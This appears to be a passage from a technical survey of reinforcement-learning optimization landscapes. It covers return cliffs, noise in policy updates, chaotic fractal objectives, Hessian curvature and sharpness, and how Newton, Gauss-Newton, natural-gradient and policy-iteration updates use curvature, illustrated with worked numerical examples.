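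A precise gradient can also lead to a worse policy if the step is too long. Sullivan and colleagues took checkpoints (saved copies of the policy) from throughout training. At each one, they estimated the gradient from a million environment steps, scaled it to a standard length, and measured the return at points along it. At some checkpoints the return stayed level or rose briefly, then fell sharply. They counted a fall as a cliff if the return dropped by at least half within a distance of 0.04 and the drop was at least a quarter of the range of returns across all checkpoints in that environment.

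For comparison, one step of Adam with a learning rate of 0.0003 moves a network with 5,000 parameters by about 0.02 if every parameter moves by the full learning rate. A cliff can therefore be only a few updates away, although Adam does not move exactly along the gradient.

Cliffs appeared occasionally in almost every environment, and the most extreme were in easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. To check that the cliffs were not artefacts of the plots, Sullivan and colleagues resumed training from 12 checkpoints with cliffs and 12 without. They used both PPO and A2C (an older actor-critic method without clipping), each with eight combinations of learning rate and batch length.

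| Method | Change in reward at cliffs | Change in reward elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | −8.5% to −0.3% | −0.3% to +4.4% |
| PPO | −0.2% to +0.1% | −0.4% to +0.4% |

A2C lost reward at the cliffs in all eight settings and gained elsewhere in seven of them, which is good evidence that the cliffs are real. The evidence that PPO avoids them is weaker. PPO also barely changed the reward at ordinary checkpoints, so it may have avoided losing reward at the cliffs only because it took very small steps. Sullivan and colleagues add that they did not isolate which part of PPO makes the difference, and that some of their settings were deliberately poor. Their experiment does not show how often cliffs disrupt well-tuned training.

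### How much one update changes the return

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, measured how ordinary updates affect return. They took 600 policies from training runs of PPO, SAC and TD3 (an actor-critic method with a deterministic policy). For each policy, they computed the next update 1,000 times, each time from a different batch of data, and ran every resulting policy for up to 1,000 steps. The simulated robot always started in the same state, the physics was deterministic and the policies took no random actions, so any differences in return came from the parameters alone.

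On the four-legged "ant" task, policies with similar average returns had very different spreads of returns. For many of them, a single update sometimes cut the return to less than half its most common value. For the worst of these policies, this happened in roughly 10 per cent of updates.

The researchers then compared successful and failing runs from the same neighbourhood, using TD3 policies. The robots in both runs usually earned reward at almost the same rate until one made a misstep. In Walker2d, it fell and the episode ended. In HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end early, it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. Ending an episode after a fall makes the landscape rougher, because a tiny change in the parameters can decide whether the robot keeps collecting reward. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022)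 also identifies early termination as an additional source of discontinuities in a humanoid task.

These results describe the return from one starting state, whereas J averages over starting states and random actions. If the jump occurs at slightly different parameters for each starting state, averaging turns it into a steep but continuous slope. Rahn and colleagues found similar effects from other starting states, but this does not show how rough J is.

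They also found structure on a larger scale. The return usually fell into a deep valley along a straight line between two equally good policies from different training runs. There was typically no valley between policies from the same run, even when one was in a noisy neighbourhood and the other in a smooth one. They used this finding to move policies towards smoother regions without losing much return, by rejecting updates that would make very low returns more common.

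Later work confirmed the noise but found the remedy less reliable. In *Moments Matter*, Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) trained PPO on four simulated robots with ten seeds each and measured the standard deviation of the return after one update. They compared PPO with the rejection method and with their own method, which has the critic predict the whole distribution of returns and lowers the advantage when that distribution has heavy tails.

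| Task | PPO | Rejecting risky updates | Penalising heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

Both methods reduced the spread on three tasks and increased it on HalfCheetah. Jabs and colleagues suggest that PPO is unstable when its critic tracks the actual returns poorly. The correlation between critic and returns was 0.74 on HalfCheetah and between 0.20 and 0.50 on the other tasks. This fits their explanation, but four tasks are too few to establish it.

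The width of a good region also depends on the training algorithm. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how far a policy's parameters can be randomly changed before it stops solving its task. In simple control and grid-world tasks, this distance was 2.2 to 5.7 times as large for evolution strategies as for PPO, depending on the threshold. Evolution strategies try many randomly altered copies of a policy and move towards the better ones, so they favour policies that still do well after small changes. The comparison excludes policies that failed their task, including 27 per cent of those trained with PPO.

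### Why the objective may have no derivative

A landscape can also be rough at every scale. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) show how this can happen when the environment is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially, at a rate λ called the Lyapunov exponent. Two trajectories that start a distance δ apart are about δ exp(λt) apart after t steps.

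Suppose the policy and the environment are deterministic. If one parameter changes by a small amount δ, the effect on J has two parts.

1. While the trajectories are still close, the rewards at step t differ by about δeλᵗ. Discounting multiplies this by γᵗ, so the contributions change by a factor of γe^λ at each step. If this factor is below 1, which means λ < −ln γ, they add up to a constant times δ, so the slope is bounded.
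2. If the factor is above 1, the contributions keep growing until the trajectories are as far apart as the environment allows. This takes about T = ln(1/δ)/λ steps. From then on the rewards are effectively unrelated, and the remaining difference in return can be as large as a constant times γᵀ/(1−γ).

Substituting T gives γᵀ = δ^α, where

α = −ln γ / λ.

If J changes by δ^α over a step of size δ, and α is below 1, then the change divided by δ is δ^(α−1), which goes to infinity as δ goes to zero. J then has no finite slope at that point, and therefore no Hessian.

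The table shows the effect of the discount factor for λ = 0.1, where small differences grow by about 10 per cent per step.

| γ | −ln γ | α | Reduction in δ that halves the change in J |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.105 | at least 1 | 2 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0101 | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.010 | about 10³⁰ times |

The Hessian may not exist even when the gradient does. The second derivative of the state with respect to a parameter generally grows like e^(2λt), so by the same reasoning, γe^(2λ) must be below 1. For λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, this factor is 0.90 × 1.22 = 1.10, although the corresponding factor for the gradient is just below 1.

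Wang and colleagues' theorem bounds how much J can change, so it does not prove that every chaotic problem is rough. With a constant reward, for example, J is flat whatever the dynamics. But they also construct examples where the change is as large as the bound allows.

They also tested three standard tasks. They drew parameters from a normal distribution centred on a randomly chosen policy and measured how the variance of J depended on the distribution's width. If J has a bounded slope, the variance should shrink at least as fast as the square of the width. The fitted power was 1.98 for an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, but the corresponding α was only 0.43 for the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum. Plots for the acrobot and the hopper became rougher as γ rose towards 0.99.

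These policies had random weights, whereas a trained policy may stabilise the system it controls. The experiments also summed only the first 1,000 steps, and Wang and colleagues point out that J is smooth over any finite horizon if the dynamics are differentiable. That smoothness may not help much in practice, because with λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99 the discounted effect of a parameter change can grow by a factor of about 10³⁹ in 1,000 steps. A slope that steep exists, but it predicts J only for parameter changes far too small to be useful.

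Random actions help more, because the policy gradient theorem differentiates the action probabilities, not the environment. For a normally distributed action with a fixed standard deviation σ and rewards between 0 and 1, the theorem bounds the slope of J by about 0.8L/((1−γ)²σ), where L is the most that the mean action can change per unit of the parameter. J therefore has a derivative even if the environment is chaotic. But the bound is still as large as 80,000L for γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.1, and it goes to infinity as σ goes to zero. In Wang and colleagues' example of a rough landscape with a stochastic policy, the roughness is exactly where the policy stops being random.

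### The directions of highest curvature

When the Hessian exists, researchers can measure its largest eigenvalues without storing the whole matrix. *Identifying Policy Gradient Subspaces* (Schneider et al., 2024) did this for PPO and SAC on 12 simulated control tasks with ten seeds each. It used up to a million state-action pairs for each estimate and analysed the actor and the critic separately. The plotted PPO spectra had a few large eigenvalues and a great many near zero, so the almost spherical plots from 2019 gave an incomplete picture.

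They then measured how much of the gradient g lies in the 100 directions with the largest eigenvalues. If P projects a vector onto these directions, the share is

‖Pg‖² / ‖g‖².

The share is 1 if the gradient lies entirely within these directions. For 100 random directions, the expected share is 100 divided by the number of parameters, which is about 0.02 for PPO's networks, 0.0014 for SAC's actor and 0.0007 for its critic. The measured shares were well above these values for both algorithms. They were higher for critics than for actors, and often higher for SAC's actor than for PPO's. The share was still considerable when the Hessian was estimated from only 2,048 samples.

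The directions also persisted. Schneider and colleagues compared the directions found after 100,000 steps with those found later. The overlap declined but was still considerable at 500,000 steps. For SAC, it dropped slightly further at about 1.1 million steps, when new experience had replaced all the data stored at the first measurement. A later section covers algorithms that exploit this structure.

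A large share is unsurprising near a stationary point, because the gradient there is approximately the Hessian times the displacement from that point, so each component is proportional to the curvature in its direction. If 100 directions have a curvature of 1,000 and 4,900 have a curvature of 1, and the parameters are equally far from the optimum in all of them, the first 100 contain 99.995 per cent of the squared gradient. They also account for about 95 per cent of the remaining improvement, but only 2 per cent of the squared distance to the optimum. A large share therefore does not mean that the parameters are close to their best values in the other directions.

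Schneider and colleagues suggest that their result explains the cliffs that Sullivan and colleagues found, since a step along the gradient is also a step in a direction of high curvature. This is plausible, but they measured the curvature of the training loss, whereas the cliffs are in the return. The explanation assumes that the loss and the return are closely linked, and Ilyas and colleagues' results cast doubt on that.

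### Sharpness and the edge of stability

The largest eigenvalue of the loss Hessian, called the sharpness, limits the step size. For a quadratic loss ½λx² (λ is now the curvature), a gradient step of size η multiplies x by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the previous one, and x diverges. With momentum, which adds β times the previous step to each new one, the limit on λ rises to (2 + 2β)/η. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200 without momentum and 380 with β = 0.9.

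In 2021, Cohen and colleagues found that supervised training often raises the sharpness to this limit. The sharpness then hovers around it, and the loss fluctuates from step to step but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. The quadratic calculation predicts divergence, but a real network's curvature changes as its parameters move, which can keep the oscillations from growing.

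In *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023) looked for the same behaviour in two value-based agents, DQN and C51. These agents have no separate policy network. DQN learns to predict the value of each action and usually picks the action with the highest value, while C51 predicts a probability distribution over returns. The experiments used simplified versions of the Atari games Breakout and Space Invaders.

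To separate the effect of the data from that of the loss, they trained each agent both on fixed datasets from an already trained agent and on its own changing experience. On fixed data, DQN's sharpness rose to the limit and fluctuated around it, as in supervised learning. When DQN learned from its own experience, the sharpness levelled off below the limit, though the loss still became less stable. C51 showed no clear edge of stability. On fixed data, its sharpness usually stayed below the limit. When C51 collected its own data, its sharpness rose far above the limit and it was also harder to train.

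The edge of stability can therefore occur in reinforcement learning, but whether it does depends on the loss and the data. The study used gradient descent with and without momentum, whereas most agents use Adam. It also measured the curvature of a loss for predicting values, and we cannot infer the shape of J from that curvature.

### Why PPO's loss sharpens as exploration shrinks

When PPO draws continuous actions from a normal distribution, the standard deviation σ controls how much the agent explores, and it often shrinks during training. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues showed in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) that this shrinkage makes PPO's loss much sharper.

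The main step is a short calculation. For a one-dimensional action a, let ξ = (a − μ)/σ be its distance in standard deviations from the mean μ, which the network outputs. Up to a constant that does not depend on the network's parameters, log π = −ξ²/2. Differentiating with respect to the parameters gives

∇log π = (ξ/σ) ∇μ.

PPO's surrogate weights each advantage A by the ratio r between the action's new and old probabilities. For any probability, ∇²π = π(∇log π ∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π). A sample that PPO does not clip therefore contributes

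H = rA [ ((ξ² − 1)/σ²) ∇μ∇μᵀ + (ξ/σ) ∇²μ ].

As σ shrinks, the first term dominates and grows as 1/σ². Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies it by 100, so the largest stable step size falls by the same factor. Grieco and colleagues prove that the expected sharpness of a single sample's contribution grows at least as fast as 1/σ² if σ changes little between updates and the weights rA do not vanish as σ shrinks. They also prove that for a fixed batch, some eigenvalues grow as 1/σ² unless the leading terms cancel exactly.

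J itself need not become sharper as σ shrinks. Suppose an agent makes a single decision with reward −a², and the mean action is θ. Then J = −θ² − σ², whose curvature is −2 for every σ. Individual curvature samples vary much more as σ shrinks, but they still average −2. Many versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. With this rescaling, θ = 1 and 10,000 samples, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the size of the average curvature from 10 to 100, and the sampling noise from about 3 to more than 300.

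J can also sharpen at a cliff in the reward. If the reward is 1 for a > 0 and 0 otherwise, J is the probability that the action is positive, and its largest curvature is about 0.24/σ². Random actions blur the cliff over a width of about σ, so the blur narrows and the curvature grows as exploration shrinks.

To test the prediction, Grieco and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with 30 seeds and reset σ to its initial value every 500 iterations. The resets changed σ quickly while the rest of the policy changed slowly, so changes in sharpness were easier to attribute to σ. The fitted sharpness grew roughly as 1/σ², and the gradient's length grew slightly faster than 1/σ. They measured sharpness on the batches that PPO trains on, so the result applies to the sampled loss. They had no efficient way to check the assumptions behind the sharpness theorem directly.

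In a second experiment, Grieco and colleagues studied loss of plasticity, a network's declining ability to learn new tasks. A simulated ant had to keep walking while the ground's friction changed every 2 million steps. Under standard PPO, σ shrank and reward eventually collapsed. Two methods known to prevent the collapse also kept σ larger, so the researchers tried to separate the effects.

- They kept PPO's shrinking σ but made the learning rate proportional to σ². The collapse disappeared, but the reward stayed just above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods.
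- They gave standard PPO the larger σ of one of the better methods. Its reward then became comparable to that method's.

The first result suggests that overly large steps cause the collapse, but that small steps alone do not restore the ability to adapt. The second result cannot show how much of the benefit comes from lower curvature, because a larger σ also makes the agent explore more. Ahmed and colleagues' earlier finding that more random policies learned faster on Hopper and Walker is ambiguous for the same reason.

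Resetting σ also helped the robot arm adapt after the researchers locked one of its joints. On a real arm, the score rose from about −0.01 to 0.045. The researchers tested 50 target positions but only one trained policy per method, so the simulated result can transfer to hardware, but one policy is too few to show how reliably.

### Do neural agents get stuck at saddle points?

None of these studies tests whether a neural agent has stopped at a saddle point. Schneider and colleagues came closest by computing Hessian eigenvalues during training. But they used the training loss instead of J, and they did not check whether the gradient had vanished or whether moving along an eigenvector improved the return. The weak agents in Sullivan and colleagues' Atari plots were in flat or noisy regions, which looks more like a plateau than a saddle point, but random slices could easily miss an escape direction.

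A convincing test for a saddle would start with an agent whose training has stalled and estimate the gradient of J precisely enough to show that it is close to zero. It would then look for an eigenvector of J's Hessian with a positive eigenvalue and measure the return along it on both sides of the current parameters. At a strict saddle, J rises in both directions. On an ordinary slope it rises in only one, and on a plateau neither change may be large enough to measure. The test would need many episodes per point, because a small gain from escaping a saddle is hard to distinguish from noise in the returns.

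## How can a policy update use curvature?

An update can take curvature into account by multiplying the gradient by a matrix M before each step:

θ ← θ + ηM∇J.

For plain gradient ascent, M is the identity matrix. If M is positive definite, meaning that vᵀMv is positive for every nonzero vector v, a small enough step raises J unless the gradient is zero. Newton's method, the Gauss-Newton methods and the natural gradient differ only in their choice of M. Policy iteration is also a form of Newton's method, but it is applied to an equation for the value function instead of to J.

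### The Hessian of a policy objective

The policy gradient theorem gives ∇J = 1/(1−γ) · E[Q∇log π], where ∇log π(a|s) is called the score. Three parts of this formula depend on θ, and differentiating each of them gives the Hessian.

1. The score changes, which contributes Q∇²log π.
2. The action value changes, which contributes ∇Q∇log πᵀ.
3. The agent visits different states and takes different actions. To find this effect, treat the vector Q∇log π as a reward that the agent collects at every step, so that ∇J is the expected total. Applying the policy gradient theorem again gives the score multiplied by the total of this "reward" from the current step onwards. The current step supplies Q∇log π. The later steps add up to ∇Q, because θ affects Q(s,a) only through the actions that come after a.

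Adding these contributions gives

H = 1/(1−γ) · E[ Q∇log π∇log πᵀ + Q∇²log π + ∇log π∇Qᵀ + ∇Q∇log πᵀ ].

Furmston and Lever (2015), in *A Gauss-Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes*, call this expansion the policy Hessian theorem, although it predates their paper. The first part is the outer-product term, the second is the log-policy term, and the last two are the cross terms.

The outer-product and log-policy terms largely cancel. In the two-action example with rewards of 1 and 0.9, the outer-product term at s = 0.01 is 0.00989 and the log-policy term is −0.00892, which leaves a curvature of 0.00097. Adding 100 to both rewards would make each term about 100 times as large without changing the curvature. *Convergence Analysis of the Approximate Newton Method for Markov Decision Processes* (Furmston and Lever, 2013) shows that this cancellation is general. Action probabilities always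 sum to 1, so in every state the average of ∇log π∇log πᵀ + ∇²log π is zero. The part of Q that is the same for all actions therefore drops out, and the advantage A can replace Q in both terms.

For a softmax policy whose logits are linear in θ, ∇²log π is the same for every action in a state and the advantages average to zero, so the log-policy term vanishes too. In the two-action example, this leaves only the advantage-weighted outer product, which equals 0.1s(1 − s)(1 − 2s), the curvature found earlier.

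The cross terms describe how decisions at different times interact. In the two-decision example, J = pq, where p and q are the probabilities of the right choice at each step. Both diagonal entries of the Hessian are 0 and the mixed derivative is 1. No single action probability depends on both p and q, so the mixed derivative comes entirely from the cross terms.

The cross terms are also the hardest to estimate. The other two terms need only estimates of Q or A and derivatives of the policy, which the agent can compute. The cross terms need ∇Q, which measures how Q changes when a parameter change alters all later behaviour. By the policy gradient theorem, ∇Q is an expectation over later steps, so the cross terms involve pairs of steps, about 500,000 of them in an episode of 1,000 steps.

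*Quasi-Newton Compatible Actor-Critic for Deterministic Policies* (2025) attributes the difficulty to this recursion, since both the visited states and the value function depend on the policy. Long episodes add to the difficulty. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that the usual sampled Hessian contains a sum over the whole episode, whose upper bound grows with the episode's length. The paper derives another expression whose bound does not depend on the length. This makes long episodes manageable in theory, but a bounded estimate can still be noisy.

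### Newton's step

Newton's method uses M = −H⁻¹. With a step size of 1, it moves to the point where the local quadratic model of J has zero gradient.

Newton's method converges very quickly near a local maximum with negative curvature in every direction. The one-dimensional LQR problem from the section on linear control shows the same behaviour for a minimum. Its cost is (1 + k²)/(k(2 − k)), which is lowest at k = 0.618. Starting from k = 1, Newton's method reduces the error from 0.38 to 0.049, then 0.0026, then 0.00001. This convergence is quadratic, meaning that each error is at most a constant times the square of the previous one. The method also adapts to high curvature. From k = 1.9, where a gradient step of size 0.16 would make the system unstable, it moves only to k = 1.85.

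Newton's method does not depend on the units of the parameters. If a designer measures one parameter in degrees instead of radians, gradient ascent follows a different path, but Newton's method produces the same sequence of policies. Furmston and Lever prove that their Gauss-Newton methods share this property for any invertible linear change of parameters.

However, a flat point of the quadratic model can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, Newton's method moves by −g/λ, where g is the slope in that direction. The step goes uphill if λ is negative and downhill if λ is positive.

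For J = pq, a full Newton step from any starting point leads to p = q = 0, the worst policy, because J is quadratic and has no other stationary point. At p = q = 0.3, for example, both slopes are 0.3 and the Newton step is −0.3 in each parameter.

### Gauss-Newton methods

The original Gauss-Newton method fits models by least squares and leaves out a part of the Hessian that is hard to compute and often small near a good fit. Furmston and Lever apply the same idea to policies in two versions of the method. The two-term version drops only the cross terms from the Hessian, while the one-term version keeps only the log-policy term.

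The two-term version is a good approximation if the cross terms vanish near the optimum. They vanish if a small change in θ leaves the value of every state unchanged to first order. A local optimum of J guarantees this only on average over starting states, because a parameter change could help in one state and hurt in another. Furmston and Lever call a policy class value consistent if such trade-offs never occur. Tabular policies are always value consistent. For any value-consistent class, the cross terms vanish at any local optimum whose policy keeps returning to every state. With a step size of 1, the two-term version then converges superlinearly, meaning the ratio of each error to the previous one tends to zero.

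In two small mazes, the agent sees only the walls around its current cell, so some cells look alike. In the first, a hallway, the best action is the same in all the cells that look alike, so the cross terms vanish as the policy approaches the optimum. At a distance of about 0.003 from the optimum, they are roughly 600 times smaller than the rest of the Hessian. In the second, McCallum's grid, three cells look alike, but the agent should go up in two of them and down in the third. There the cross terms are larger than the rest of the Hessian even at the optimum, so dropping them gives a poor approximation.

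The two-term version is not guaranteed to go uphill, because its matrix can have eigenvalues of either sign. In a problem with a single decision, there are no cross terms to drop, so the two-term version is Newton's method and has the same flaw. Furmston and Lever suggest standard corrections, such as adding a ridge term (a multiple of the identity matrix) to make all the eigenvalues negative.

The one-term version guarantees that small enough steps go uphill if rewards are non-negative and the policy meets either of two conditions.

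- **Log-concavity.** If log π is a concave function of θ for every state and action, then ∇²log π has no positive eigenvalue. Multiplying it by a non-negative Q and averaging does not change this. Softmax policies with linear logits qualify, as do normal distributions with a fixed spread and a mean that is linear in θ.
- **Equal log-curvature.** If ∇²log π is the same for every action in a state, it equals minus the average of ∇log π∇log πᵀ in that state, which has no positive eigenvalue either.

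Either condition rules out positive eigenvalues but not zero ones, which occur when parameters are redundant. Neural networks generally meet neither condition, because their outputs are not linear in their weights.

When the guarantee holds, the one-term version is also easy to tune, because it converges for any fixed step size between 0 and 2 near a local optimum with negative curvature in every direction. Convergence is normally linear, meaning the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per update.

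A weakness of the one-term version is that its steps depend on the zero point of the rewards. In the two-action example, a step changes the logit difference d by 0.1/J, or about 0.11 at s = 0.01. Adding the same constant to both rewards leaves the problem unchanged, but adding 100 reduces the step to 0.001, and subtracting 0.9 instead increases it to 100. The common part of the rewards would cancel between the two terms, but the method keeps only one of them, so the common part stays in the matrix.

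### The natural gradient

The natural gradient uses the Fisher information matrix,

F = E[ ∇log π∇log πᵀ ],

averaged over the states that the current policy visits and the actions it takes. The matrix M is F⁻¹.

F measures how much a parameter change alters the policy. The usual measure of the difference between two probability distributions is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. For a small parameter change δ, the KL divergence between the old and new policies, averaged over visited states, is about ½δᵀFδ. *Understanding the Effects of Second-Order Approximations in Natural Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the update by combining this with a linear model of the objective. The goal is to maximise

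∇Jᵀδ − λ · ½δᵀFδ,

where λ sets the penalty for changing the policy. The solution is δ = F⁻¹∇J/λ. The second derivatives in this calculation are those of the KL divergence, and J contributes only its slope.

F therefore differs from the Hessian of J. Apart from the factor 1/(1−γ), it is the outer-product term with every Q replaced by 1, so the rewards do not appear in it. In the two-action example with d as the parameter, F is s(1 − s). F is 0.0099 at both s = 0.01 and s = 0.99, but the curvature of J is +0.00097 at the first point and −0.00097 at the second. At s = 0.5, the curvature is zero and F reaches its maximum of 0.25.

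F never has a negative eigenvalue, so, unlike Newton's method, the natural gradient does not tend to go downhill. But F does not distinguish a maximum from a saddle point. The natural gradient also scales with the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles the step, whereas the Newton step stays the same.

F may not have an inverse. With two logits as parameters, for example, F has a zero eigenvalue in the redundant direction, as the Hessian does. *GeNGA*, by Thomas, generalises the method to such cases. Agarwal and colleagues use the pseudoinverse, which inverts F only in the directions that change the policy.

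For a tabular softmax policy, the update then becomes very simple. Each logit changes by

η/(1−γ) · A(s,a).

The action's probability and the share of time spent in the state cancel out of the update, which removes both kinds of plateau described earlier, at least when the advantages are known exactly.

Starting from equal probabilities, with rewards between 0 and 1, the gap after T updates is at most

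log|A|/(ηT) + 1/((1−γ)²T),

where |A| is the number of actions. If η is at least (1−γ)² log|A|, this gives the limit of 2/((1−γ)²ε) updates mentioned earlier. The bound does not contain the coverage coefficient, and it sets no upper limit on η.

In practice the agent has to estimate the advantages, and it has little data from states it rarely visits. Agarwal and colleagues show that the natural gradient is the solution to a least-squares problem, so the agent does not have to invert F. It looks for the vector w that minimises the average of (A − wᵀ∇log π)², and w/(1−γ) is the natural gradient. They analyse a variant that fits Q instead of A, for softmax policies with linear logits, and its error bound shrinks only as 1/√T. Coverage matters again once the agent learns from samples, because the effect of estimation error depends on how well the training data cover the states that a good policy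 would visit.

*Quasi-Newton Iteration in Deterministic Policy Gradient* (2022) shows that, for deterministic policies, the Fisher matrix used by the natural gradient need not approach the Hessian at the optimum, so convergence need not be superlinear. The paper proposes an approximate Hessian that does become exact at the optimum. *Computationally efficient Gauss-Newton reinforcement learning for model predictive control* (2025) builds on this approximation for controllers that plan ahead with a model, because the exact Hessian takes too much computation for most applications.

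### Policy iteration as Newton's method

Kakade (2001) observed in *A Natural Policy Gradient* that the natural gradient moves towards the greedy action, the one with the highest estimated value, rather than just a better one. As η grows, the softmax update puts nearly all the probability on the action with the largest advantage. In the limit, it chooses the greedy action in every state, as policy iteration does.

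Policy iteration solves the Bellman equation,

V(s) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′) },

where the sum is over next states s′. The unknowns are the values of the states, not the policy parameters. Newton's method can solve equations as well as maximise functions: it replaces the equation with a linear approximation at the current guess, solves that, and repeats.

1. Given the current values V, find the action that achieves the maximum in each state.
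2. Fix those actions. The right-hand side is now linear in V.
3. Solve the linear equation. The solution is the value function of the policy that takes those actions.

These are exactly the steps of policy iteration. *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)* (Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues, 2022) proves this formally and traces the connection to the late 1960s. "Semismooth" refers to the kinks in the equation where two actions tie for the maximum. The matrix in the Newton step is I − γP, where P contains the transition probabilities under the greedy policy. This matrix contains first derivatives of the Bellman equation and no second derivatives of J, so the speed of policy iteration is not evidence that the Hessian of J is useful.

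In Bhandari and Russo's two-state problem, the best policy is to cross to the right and stay there. The two approaches can behave very differently on this problem if the agent starts with a policy of always going left.

| Policy | Value on the left | Value on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Always go left | −5 | −6 |
| Stay on the current side | −5 | 0 |
| Always go right | −2 | 0 |

Policy iteration reaches the optimum in two updates. As explained earlier, gradient ascent on J cannot leave the first policy if every episode starts on the left. Policy iteration avoids this problem because it improves the policy in every state, including those the current policy never visits. This requires knowing the value of each action in every state.

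Near the solution, Newton's method converges quadratically because the error of a linear approximation is proportional to the square of the distance. With finitely many states and actions, policy iteration converges even faster because the Bellman equation consists of linear pieces, one for each deterministic policy. Once V is close enough to the solution, every policy that is greedy with respect to V is optimal, so the next step gives the exact solution.

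Gargiani and colleagues' proof assumes that any policy that is greedy for some values is greedy on a set of values with an interior. Policy iteration still finishes in finitely many updates without this assumption. A more practical concern is that the region where convergence is fast can be tiny if two actions are nearly tied.

Value iteration takes less computation per update because it replaces the matrix I − γP with the identity and so never has to solve a linear system. However, each update is only guaranteed to reduce the error by a factor of γ. In the two-state problem, it needs 29 updates to bring the same starting values within 0.01 of the solution. The number of operations needed to solve the system directly grows with the cube of the number of states, reaching on the order of a trillion per update for 10,000 states.

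### What regularisation adds

An entropy bonus with temperature τ smooths the kinks in the Bellman equation. It replaces the maximum over actions with τ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/τ), which is differentiable everywhere, and turns the greedy policy into a softmax with logits Q/τ. *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) proves that regularised policy iteration is exactly Newton's method on the smoothed Bellman equation. SAC approximates regularised policy iteration.

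They also prove quadratic convergence, without any assumption about ties, once the largest error in Q is below

(2/3) · τ(1−γ)/γ.

The size of this region does not depend on the number of states or actions, but it can be small. For γ = 0.99 and τ = 0.1, its radius is about 0.0007, while returns can be as large as 100. Outside the region, the general theory guarantees only that each update multiplies the error by at most γ, so reaching the region from an error of 100 could take about 1,200 updates. Actual runs are usually much faster. A smaller τ brings the solution closer to the optimum of the original problem but shrinks the region in proportion.

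An agent can also save computation by evaluating each new policy only approximately. If it iterates the linear equation M times instead of solving it exactly, each update near the solution multiplies the error by about γᴹ, which is 0.37 for γ = 0.99 and M = 100.

Entropy regularisation also connects policy iteration to the Hessian of the objective. In *Approximate Newton Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Li, Gupta and colleagues (2021) write the Hessian of the regularised objective with respect to the action probabilities as a diagonal matrix, which comes from the entropy bonus, plus a remainder that vanishes at the optimum. Using only the diagonal matrix in Newton's method gives the regularised natural gradient, which with a full step matches regularised policy iteration. This update therefore converges quadratically near the optimum. They call the match between the approximate Newton method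 and the natural gradient more or less a coincidence, because the Fisher matrix used in the natural gradient was not designed to approximate second derivatives of an objective.

In the two-action example with τ = 0.1, a full step of this kind moves s from 0.01 to the regularised optimum at 0.73. One step is enough because there is only one state, so the values do not depend on the policy.

### The updates on the two-action example

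The table compares the updates on the original objective, without an entropy bonus. Each run starts at s = 0.01 and continues until both actions are equally likely. The absolute-curvature method divides the slope by the absolute value of the curvature.

| Update | Change in d at s = 0.01 | Change in d at s = 0.49 | Updates to reach s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on two logits, step 0.4 | 0.0008 | 0.020 | about 1,350 |
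| Natural gradient, step 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 46 |
| One-term Gauss-Newton, step 1 | 0.111 | 0.105 | about 42 |
| Absolute curvature | 1.02 | 50 | 4 |
| Newton, or two-term Gauss-Newton | −1.02 | −50 | never |

Gradient ascent is slow because its step is proportional to s(1 − s), which is tiny on the plateau. Dividing the gradient by F removes this factor and leaves a constant step of 0.1, the difference between the two rewards. The one-term Gauss-Newton step is the natural gradient divided by J, and J is close to 1 throughout.

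Dividing the gradient by the absolute curvature cancels both s(1 − s) and the difference in rewards, leaving a step of 1/|1 − 2s|. Over four updates, the probability s of the better action rises from 0.01 to 0.027, 0.075, 0.21 and then 0.59.

The plain Newton step has the same size, but the curvature is positive on the plateau, so the step goes downhill, and one update lowers s from 0.01 to 0.0036. Above s = 0.5, the Newton step goes uphill, but convergence is not quadratic because the optimum is at infinity. Each step raises d by only about 1, which reduces the remaining gap by a factor of about e, or 2.7.

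The update counts are not a general ranking of the methods, because some of the step sizes are arbitrary. With a step size of 10, the natural gradient would need 5 updates instead of 46. The difference between the natural gradient and plain gradient ascent is more meaningful, because no fixed step size suits plain gradient ascent on both the plateau and the steep middle of the curve.

All these updates use exact derivatives. With a single sampled episode and no baseline, the natural gradient step at s = 0.01 would be −0.91 or +100 instead of 0.1, because dividing by F amplifies the noise as well as the slope.

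### Why the step needs a limit

The absolute-curvature step grows without bound as s approaches 0.5, reaching 500 at s = 0.499. At s = 0.5 the step is infinite because the curvature is zero, which makes the quadratic model a straight line with no highest point.

A huge step is harmless in this example because J always increases with d. But if a noisy estimate gave the slope the wrong sign at s = 0.499, d would fall by 500 and the better action would have a probability of about 10⁻²¹⁷, so the agent would practically never try it again.

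Damping prevents this by adding a positive amount to the absolute curvature before dividing. Adding 0.0125 limits the change in d to 2, but it also reduces the first step on the plateau from 1.02 to 0.07, because the curvature there is far smaller than 0.0125. The run then takes 19 updates.

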